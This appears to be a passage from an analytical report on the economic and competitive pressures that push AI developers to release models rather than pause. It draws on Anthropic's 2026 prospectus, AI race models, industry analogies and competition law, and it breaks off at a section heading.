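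Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company lost $80.7bn in the first half of the year. Of this, $72.4bn was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). The shares Anthropic might owe became more valuable as the company's value rose, so it recorded a loss although no cash left the business. Anthropic's operating loss was $693m, and its operations brought in $3.9bn of cash.

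Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56bn in the second quarter to $16.96bn in the third, but its operating profit of $974m became a loss of $567m. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company blamed $5bn of short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity booked in advance, and a $2bn non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn.

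The company therefore has little current profit to lose from a pause, but its owners could lose future profits, which investors value highly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.5tn at the $83 offer price, including shares it may still issue.

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4bn of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. The four largest commitments are to Broadcom (about $161bn), Google ($121bn), SpaceX's AI unit (up to $120.5bn) and Amazon ($110bn), according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic also expects to spend at least $125bn on Google's chips, which is not included in the total because the deal has no fixed amount.

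Many of these contracts require a minimum purchase. Anthropic must pay its main cloud suppliers "regardless of actual usage", according to the blogger thezvi's account of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If it buys less from Google than it promised, it must pay the difference, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Most of its customers, however, pay for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

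That danger depends on when the payments are due. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), based on a draft of the prospectus, reported that Anthropic planned to spend $518bn in the coming year. The Tech Portal, citing the amended prospectus, reports that only $69.8bn is due within 12 months. That is still about $17.5bn a quarter, slightly more than the company's third-quarter revenue.

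Anthropic could pay what is due in the first year without any revenue. It had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then received about $79bn from the listing, and six companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, agreed to buy another $26bn of shares privately. The total, about $237bn, is more than three times the amount due, though the company also has to pay its staff. A three-month delay to one model would not come close to bankrupting it, but several years of disappointing sales could.

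Anthropic therefore resembles a mine during a price boom more than a factory that cannot pay its lenders. The studies of firms short of money have little bearing on such a company, but the mining study suggests that plentiful cash does not protect safety when each day of production becomes more valuable.

OpenAI's commitments looked larger than Anthropic's relative to revenue. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a social media post that the company expected annualised revenue above $20bn by the end of that year and had commitments of about $1.4tn over eight years. That was about 70 times the revenue, while Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Altman's figures are a year older than Anthropic's, and his total may have included plans that OpenAI could scale back.

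Anthropic's shareholders would bear most of the cost of a pause. The minimum payments it owes protect its suppliers, but some suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon and Google each own more than $100bn of its shares, so each could receive every payment and still lose money if the share price fell. Customers would lose the use of a better model, and if Anthropic defaulted, its lenders and suppliers would lose money too.

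Some safeguards cost revenue even without a pause. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Applied to revenue from the first nine months, that share is $1.7bn to $2.3bn, which the company would not have earned if it had caught all of those customers at the start.

### What a three-month delay would cost

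The cost of delaying a model depends on what its customers would do instead. Suppose Anthropic would earn $17bn in a quarter with a new model, including $10bn from the model itself. If the model arrives three months late, each customer who wanted it spends the same on an older Anthropic model, switches to a rival or spends nothing. When it arrives, half the customers who switched return immediately and the other half return after a year.

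| Assumption | Use an older model | Switch to a rival | Spend nothing | Revenue lost during the delay | Revenue lost in the following year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival exists | 90% | 0% | 10% | $1bn | $0 | $1bn |
| Most customers stay | 80% | 10% | 10% | $2bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| Many customers leave | 50% | 40% | 10% | $5bn | $8bn | $13bn |

These shares are only assumptions, but they show how much the loss depends on customers switching. The loss in the first row, where there is no rival, is the revenue incentive alone, and any additional loss in the other rows is competitive pressure. The table leaves out growth. If the model would also have brought in $3bn of new business in its first quarter, the delay would cost about $3bn more in every row.

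Anthropic's prospectus gives some reason to expect customers to switch. According to The Korea Times, the company warned that many of its largest clients have no long-term contracts and could leave. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second, and thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models while competitors improved.

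However, Hindustan Times reports that demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity in the same quarter. If so, this shortage may have limited growth more than model quality did. A delay would then cost less than the table suggests, because other customers were waiting to use the capacity.

The lost revenue is also larger than the lost profit if the company can cut its computing costs. If each dollar of sales needs 40 cents of computing that the company can cancel, $13bn in lost revenue means $7.8bn in lost profit. If minimum-purchase contracts prevent it from cancelling, the lost profit is the full $13bn unless the company finds another use for the machines. Anthropic's loss would probably fall between the two, since it could start by giving up its expensive short-term capacity.

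Even a $13bn loss is less than 1% of the company's $1.5tn value. A three-month delay would benefit the owners if it reduced the chance of a company-destroying accident by more than about 0.9 percentage points, or about 0.3 points if the loss were $4bn. Lost sales alone cannot explain why managers would release a model they thought had a 2% chance of ruining the company, if a delay would remove that danger. They may think the chance is much smaller or that waiting would not reduce it.

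Investors' reaction could cost much more than the lost sales. If they took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind and the share price fell by 5%, the owners would lose $75bn on paper. The listing strengthened this concern, because analysts now publish forecasts and employees can see what their shares are worth each day. Anthropic has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding. Many presumably date from when the company was worth far less, so if the price fell, their holders would lose almost as much per option as shareholders would per share. Staff therefore have a financial reason to avoid a disaster as well as a delay.

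Of the $13bn loss in the table's last row, $12bn goes to rivals, so most of it is not a loss to society. But if only the new model could have sped up medical research, for example, society could lose more from the delay than Anthropic's revenue suggests.

### Can company structure limit the incentive?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have structures that can put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

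The legal duty to balance profit against other interests is weak. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors can usually meet it by making an informed, rational decision without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. People whom an AI system might harm cannot sue on this basis unless they own enough shares. So the law protects directors who give up revenue, but rarely forces them to do so.

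Voting control gives more protection. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders therefore cannot remove the board for delaying a model. This should weaken the pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied, unless the founders care about the share price because they need to raise money or keep staff.

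According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, with employees receiving special votes mainly for shares they have pledged to charity. Researchers whose work Fortune (2026) covered in June prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's, but point out that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. Both groups include people who would lose money from a pause.

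A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. As part of the October 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that directors would ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security, which is stricter than the duty to balance interests. However, the foundation owned about a quarter of the business after the restructuring, so a fall in the company's value also reduces what the foundation can give away. One expert told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure made a share sale difficult.

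The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 was a test of whether a nonprofit board can overrule people with money at stake. The board said that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not have kept the company together without him. However, the dispute was not over whether to release a model, and staff may have been loyal to him for reasons other than money.

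In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, the same month it raised $30bn at a valuation of $380bn. The commentator itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, argues that the company loosened its commitments step by step as its value rose. But its value was rising throughout, so any change would have come at a higher valuation. Fear of falling behind rivals could also explain the decision.

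On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors had read about the Trust and the founders' votes in the prospectus, yet the shares rose more than 34% that day. Investors may believe that safety is good for business, or may not expect the structure to cost them much revenue.

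Both companies paused some work in 2026, which is better evidence than a promise, but they did so after security incidents that would have alarmed an ordinary company too. There is no publicly known case of the Trust's directors or the OpenAI Foundation stopping a profitable release that executives wanted, which would be stronger evidence.

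## Competitive pressure: deploying because others may

A company with patient owners and a cautious board may still release a risky model if it expects a rival to release one anyway. Competitive pressure affected the decision if the company would have acted differently had no rival been able to deploy. For example, the owner of an island's only ferry faces no competitive pressure unless a second ferry could take the passengers.

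Rivals can create this pressure in several ways. An organisation that waits may lose customers, though some will come back. It may also lose its lead permanently, for instance because a better AI model helps its developer build the next one. Its managers may also believe that a less careful rival would take its place, so holding back would make nobody safer. Because this belief is about harm to other people, even a charity with no profits to lose could act on it. Compensation for lost sales would not change the belief, but evidence that rivals were being careful might.

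### Two firms that would both rather wait

Suppose two developers can each release a model now or wait three months to finish its safeguards. Each earns $10bn if they release at the same time. A firm that releases while the other waits takes $6bn of the other's profit, and waiting costs $1bn in postponed sales. An early release causes $8bn of expected harm, of which the firm expects to pay only $2bn.

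| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A makes $9bn, B makes $9bn | A makes $3bn, B makes $14bn |
| A releases now | A makes $14bn, B makes $3bn | A makes $8bn, B makes $8bn |

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to release an AI system now or wait. Each makes $5bn more by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and make $8bn each, although they would have made $9bn each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders also bear $12bn of expected harm from the releases.

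Without a rival, firm A would wait, because waiting would cost it $1bn and save it $2bn in liability. With a rival, waiting would cost it $7bn, so competition adds $6bn to the incentive to release. But if each firm were liable for the full $8bn of harm, each would do better to wait, whatever the other did.

The result changes if falling behind does lasting damage. Suppose each firm pays for all the harm it causes, but a firm that releases second also loses investors, which costs it another $3bn. If B waits, A makes $9bn by waiting and $8bn by releasing. If B releases, A makes nothing by waiting and $2bn by releasing. Each firm now does whatever it expects the other to do, so both would keep a promise to wait if each could check on the other. In the original table, either firm would gain $5bn by breaking such a promise.

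Real developers release models repeatedly, so each can punish another for breaking a promise. That threat does less to restrain a firm that thinks one early release could put it permanently ahead.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

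The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose five teams race with μ at 2 and enmity at 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If they all choose a safety level of 0.4, each has a one in five chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 becomes half a percentage point more likely to win. Winning is worth 0.4 to it, because a win has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so it gains 0.002. But it also becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, so it loses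 0.002. The gain and loss cancel out, so no team has a reason to change its safety level, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

In this model, a team with no rivals would choose full safety, so all of the danger comes from competition. The formulas give these chances of disaster for the same μ and enmity.

| Number of teams | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
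|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more information both make the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.3. Halving the enmity in the five-team race reduces the chance of disaster to between 20% and 45%.

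Adding competitors does not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take risks, and in a field of five a weak team is unlikely to win. With μ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners) at 5 and enmity between teams at 0.5, the modelled chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

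The race model assumes that teams choose once, that one winner takes everything, and that each team knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, so its percentages are not forecasts. In the real industry, the runner-up can still earn billions. The direction of the model's results is more useful, especially the finding that a close race is the most dangerous kind. The finding on information concerns knowledge of how capable the teams are. A developer that publishes a system card warns the public about an AI system's dangers, but it may also show rivals how close they are. The race model does not include the benefit of the warning.

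### Evidence from inspection stations and airlines

Competition between New York's vehicle inspection stations shows how customers can reward a firm for harming other people. Car owners want their cars to pass the emissions test, but everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price.

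Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival led stations to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Stations had a reason to be lenient, since owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. Stations in their first year were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition.

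Stations might also cluster in places where people own cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and utilities, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. This is good evidence that competition, and not just location, caused the leniency.

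Each rival has a small effect. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that, under an older test, stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Nearby rivals would explain only a small part of that cheating, although stations further away may add some pressure.

Carmakers have also cheated on emissions. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports a study of on-road emissions that found more cheating where competition between car models was fiercer.

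*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was about 7.4% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The basic estimate was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but comparing each airline with itself over time gave a larger and more precise estimate. The link was strongest at smaller airlines, and the largest airlines showed no clear effect.

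Competition could therefore make flying more dangerous by reducing profits. But Rose found no increase in accident risk after 1978, when the United States ended most economic regulation of airlines and let them compete on price. Both findings can be true, because her study measured profits, not competition. Competition may not have reduced profits enough to matter, or safety regulation and fear of losing passengers may have kept standards up.

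The link between profits and safety is more complicated in a later study. Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and, according to BYU, where he worked, found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. This resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding on earnings forecasts and workplace injuries, and it suggests that being close to a profit target can be more dangerous than having low profits.

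### When customers bear the harm

In a separate review, Rose notes economists' argument that airlines competed on service while regulators limited price competition. Better service could include safety, because passengers are on the plane. The inspection stations also could not compete on price and competed on service instead, but for their customers good service meant ignoring the pollution.

Trout draws a similar distinction between accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt outsiders. Shavell showed that a product's maker already has a reason to take care when customers can see how safe the product is. Competition between very similar products can lead firms to spend more on safety than it is worth, to take customers from each other.

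Competition can also discourage safety research, even when customers would pay more for a safer product. Suppose research costing $100m would make a product safer and earn its maker $15 more on each sale. A company selling 10 million units would gain $150m, so it would fund the research. If five companies each sold 2 million units, each would gain only $30m, so none would fund it alone. They could share the cost, as car insurers did when they jointly funded crash research.

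Competition should push AI developers to reduce the errors that customers notice, such as broken code or leaked business data, but it gives them less reason to prevent attacks on people who aren't their customers. A filter that stops a model from helping to design a biological weapon will also block some legitimate questions from biologists, who may move to a rival with a looser filter. A developer that loosens its filter to keep them is like an inspection station that passes a polluting car to keep its owner's business, although most of these biologists have done nothing wrong.

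### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks allow developers to loosen their safeguards if rivals release riskier models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

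One argument for deploying is that once a dangerous model is available, a second one adds little danger. This depends on whether the same attack works on every model. Suppose three developers each block 99% of attempts to misuse their models, and an attacker tries all three. One developer then loosens its safeguards to block only 90%, and the other two drop to 91%, which is still stronger than the first developer's.

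| Safeguards | Attacker's chance if each attempt is independent | Attacker's chance if one trick works on every model |
|---|---|---|
| All block 99% | 3% | 1% |
| One falls to 90% | 12% | 10% |
| The other two fall to 91% | 25% | 10% |

If the same attack works on every model, the attacker will use the weakest one, and the other developers do no extra harm by loosening their safeguards. If attempts on different models succeed or fail independently, a developer that loosens its safeguards to match a careless rival doubles the attacker's chance of success. The developer that wants to loosen its safeguards also judges which case applies, and it stands to gain customers by concluding that loosening them does no extra harm.

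### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's original 2023 policy set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause.

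In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if others do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

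Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models had come close to the danger thresholds, but tests could not clearly show whether they had crossed them, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. For example, the think tank RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

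Not all of these reasons concern competition. A company with no rivals would still struggle to interpret ambiguous tests or keep out state hackers. But it could respond by waiting, so the decision to drop the pledge, and not just redesign the tests, does seem to depend on rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive gave *TIME* that explanation, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

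Anthropic retained some commitments to delay, but they depend on its position relative to competitors. They cover only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
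| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its safeguards at least match theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind. In the race model, the leader takes the least care when its lead is small, and Anthropic's commitments are also weakest then. The company could still choose to delay, and it promises regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, kept the argument about rivals and changed the definition of a highly capable model.

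In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that earlier versions mentioned doing so if other developers did not make similar commitments. In his view, people had wrongly come to see the policy as a way for the company to bind itself.

Critics dispute how clear this was. One reader discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said companies would delay "if needed" until safeguards were ready, and thought it would be odd to read this as a promise to delay only if others did too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. According to a copy of that post, Eliezer Yudkowsky,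 a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Another commenter asked for evidence that he had called it empty in advance.

Both sides can be right about the wording, since a company can reserve the right to revise a promise that most people take to be firm. Whether the old pledge changed anything matters more. Anthropic says it did, because having to comply led the company to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

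Competition can also raise standards if Anthropic's example influenced the two companies, though they might have written such policies anyway. The pledge seems to have worked while complying was manageable, and Anthropic withdrew it before complying could become very burdensome, which limits how much anyone should rely on its replacement. The company's argument about rivals also leaves out that competitors can now cite its decision to drop the pledge as a reason not to pause either.

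### The argument for staying at the front

Anthropic's reasoning belongs to a broader argument that a careful developer should stay among the leaders. That argument depends on several premises and fails if any important one is wrong.

The argument depends on others building advanced AI whether or not the careful developer takes part. This is plausible for any single company, but a new competitor can also speed up the rest. Suppose three careless developers each have a 3% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one does is about 8.7%. That total falls to 6.9% if a careful developer with a 1% chance replaces one of them, but rises to 9.6% if it joins as a fourth. When former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, they added a competitor, although the company may also have taken talent and customers from less careful ones.

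For this argument to hold, the developer also has to be more careful than whoever would replace it. Managers at every company can believe this of their own company, but they cannot all be right. If a developer pauses, its customers might move to another careful company rather than the most reckless one, so the fair comparison is with the rivals that would gain its business.

Supporters also argue that only a leading developer can study the most dangerous models and influence laws and industry standards. Some safety research does require the newest models, but outside evaluators can sometimes get access to them without building their own, and a developer slightly behind the leaders could still do much of the work. A developer could also train a leading model for research without selling it to millions of people. It may need the revenue to pay for the next model, but its safety work then depends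 on the sales that create some of the risk.

It also matters whether the developer would use its lead to slow down when the danger became serious. Anthropic's 2026 commitments offer some support for the idea that it would, because the company promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. But it would stop delaying once it no longer believed it had a significant lead, and a delay gives rivals time to catch up. A lead of six months therefore allows at most about six months of extra caution, and less if the company uses part of it to release products.

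Finally, the benefits of the developer's influence have to exceed the harm its own models cause and any harm from speeding up the race. Nobody has measured these benefits or harms. The people weighing them usually own shares in the company, so outsiders have reason to check their judgement. The argument could still be right, and a world in which only careless companies stayed in the race could well be worse. But it could be used to defend almost any release, so it is persuasive only if the developer can name a release that it would rule out.

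### Calls to slow down together

If competitive pressure causes a risky release, the remedy is for rivals to slow down together. In July 2026, employees of AI companies argued for this in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

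Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised to do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company loses few customers by having evaluators inside it, so accepting them is weak evidence that it would give up a lead. Evaluators could still make a later agreement possible by checking whether each company was keeping its promise, since a company can see when a rival releases a model but not when it starts training one.

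AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that a group called Irreplaceable wants to go further and has launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A pause in one country would still leave its developers worried about foreign rivals. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September relies mainly on voluntary audits.

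Competition law makes it harder for companies to coordinate on holding back a product. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to release a product could be one. Safety is not necessarily a defence. In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because the law assumes that competition is good for the public, and the court left it to Congress to make exceptions.

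Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious of agreements to delay deployment. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. In the two-firm example, an agreement to wait raises each firm's profit from $8bn to $9bn while customers wait longer for the product. It would look much like a cartel, even though it would also spare outsiders $12bn of expected harm.

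Competition law gives developers a good reason not to agree privately on a pause, but it leaves them other options. Each can delay a model on its own or ask for a law requiring a pause, and American companies can jointly lobby the government for rules that would bind them all. Sharing information about dangers is less legally risky than agreeing on release dates, provided that it does not reveal commercial plans. Congress could also exempt a supervised safety agreement from competition law.

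## Whether writing a risk down makes an organisation stop

Competition law allows developers to tell the public about the dangers they find, and leading developers publish long reports on these dangers. The reports do not necessarily make them more cautious. DuPont's managers, for example, already had the tap water results when they decided to carry on.

Writing a risk down can affect an organisation in four ways. Managers may learn something new. A jury may treat the document as proof that managers knew of the risk, and award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Workers or neighbours may read it and press for changes. And people may come to assume that someone has approved the risk because it has been documented and signed.

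Informed managers and alarmed neighbours push an organisation to take more care, while a sense of approval pushes it to carry on. Fear of juries can push it either way, because a firm can avoid punitive damages by fixing the hazard or by never studying it.

### Knowing about a risk and being bound by it

Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant notices a corroding pipe and tells her manager, so that he knows about the risk too. They measure the risk when they estimate that the pipe has a 2% chance of bursting each year, and disclose it when they tell the workers or the regulator. The measurement obliges the company to act only if it had already accepted a rule, such as closing any pipe with more than a 1% chance of bursting each year, and somebody can enforce that rule.

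An organisation can measure a risk without disclosing it or deciding in advance how to respond. DuPont measured PFOA in tap water but did not tell nearby residents. Without a rule, managers decide how to respond to a measurement after they have seen how much the response would cost.

### Making factories study their own pollution

In the 1990s, 14 American states made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce the risks, without requiring them to reach a particular level of pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* used records from just over 31,000 plants and found that the rules measurably improved environmental performance.

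This suggests that managers sometimes overlook improvements until they have to look for them. However, the plants reported their own pollution figures, and the states that adopted such rules may also have been stricter in other ways.

The result probably also depends on who gains from the improvement. A manager who finds a plant leaking expensive solvent can save money by stopping the leak, but may have no such reason to act if the plant is harming strangers. DuPont would have lost money on its incinerator unless someone made the investment worthwhile.

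### How jurors treat firms that weigh safety against cost

A firm that studies a hazard and leaves it in place may face a larger penalty than one that never studied it. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested this on 489 Americans eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case against a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40m on a safer electrical system. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the participants decided whether to add punitive damages.

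The versions differed mainly in whether the carmaker had compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives it would save. A follow-up study with 206 people tested two more versions. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises the results.

| What the carmaker did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1m |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5m |
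| Analysis valuing each life at $3m, as the safety regulator then did | no lower | $10m |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3m |
| Analysis, with an explanation that similar ones had led to safer cars | 76% | $1m |

The carmaker that used the regulator's method faced a median award ten times as large as the one that did no analysis. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the value the company placed on a life as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message.

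If all ten families sued and each won $800,000 in compensation plus the median punitive award, the carmaker that never studied the problem would pay $18m, and the one that used the regulator's method would pay $108m. The safer design cost $40m, so a company that had done the analysis would save money by switching to it. But a company that foresaw all this would save even more by not doing the analysis. Real awards would vary widely, and courts sometimes limit repeated punishment for the same conduct.

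The participants may have been right to punish the carmaker. The change cost $4m for each life saved, and Viscusi notes that economists at about that time valued preventing a death at around $7m, so by that standard the company should have made the change. But the cars of the company that did no analysis were just as dangerous, so this does not explain why the participants punished it so much less.

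MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the results but questioned Viscusi's explanation for them. Viscusi blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that it was easy to foresee. MacCoun pointed out that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight alone could not explain why some versions led to larger awards. He thought that ordinary people might disagree with economists about what makes a company blameworthy, and may think worse of someone who calculates that a death is cheaper than a repair than of someone who was careless.

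The participants also decided alone, whereas real juries deliberate. MacCoun notes that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, but David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman found in 2000 that mock juries tended to award more after deliberating than their members had favoured beforehand. The experiment is therefore better evidence that analysis can increase the penalty than of the size of the increase.

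A General Motors engineer valued each death at $200,000 and estimated that fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 a car, while moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury that had heard about the analysis awarded $4.8bn in punitive damages to people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, though the judge later cut the award to about $1.1bn. Viscusi recalculated the benefit of moving the tank using $7m a death and got $77 a car, nine times the cost, so a better analysis would have supported moving it.

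### The incentive not to investigate

In 2014, American regulators fined General Motors $35m, the maximum, for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that the company had by then linked to 13 deaths. The 315-page report of an investigation commissioned by the company mentioned no safety study of the switch. GM staff had instructions to avoid words such as "defect" in writing. They called it the "GM nod" when people in a meeting agreed to a measure that nobody intended to carry out.

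Viscusi argues that General Motors had learned from earlier verdicts not to study its own products. This is plausible, but he infers it from the absence of documents. A company that wanted to avoid an expensive recall would have reason to keep quiet even if juries were lenient. DuPont's staff also left important findings out of their memo on the 1984 meeting, 15 years before the Malibu verdict.

The law can discourage firms from staying ignorant of risks by holding them responsible for dangers they should have found. The AI Agent Accountability Act would do this by covering developers that "had reason to know" what their agents could do. A developer that skipped a test most of its rivals ran would have a weaker defence than one that ran it and acted on the result.

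Viscusi's remedy is a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects firms that meet certain conditions. If a firm used the government's method and found that a precaution cost more than it was worth, people suing the firm could not use the analysis against it. A firm that skipped a precaution its analysis had shown to be worthwhile would get no protection.

This rule's weakness is that the firm supplies the estimates. If a precaution costs $40m and the firm values each life at $9.1m, the precaution fails the test at four expected deaths and passes at five. An engineer who knows which answer the company prefers could easily lower the estimate by one death. Viscusi suggests that regulators could review and approve the analyses, but they would need enough expertise to spot an estimate chosen to suit the company.

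Other rules protect honest records without excusing the harm. American courts generally don't let victims use a repair made after an accident as proof that the company was negligent, since that would discourage repairs. American pilots who promptly report their own accidental rule-breaking to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar amnesty from the Environmental Protection Agency in 1991 brought in thousands of reports that chemical companies had withheld.

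### When outsiders can read the record

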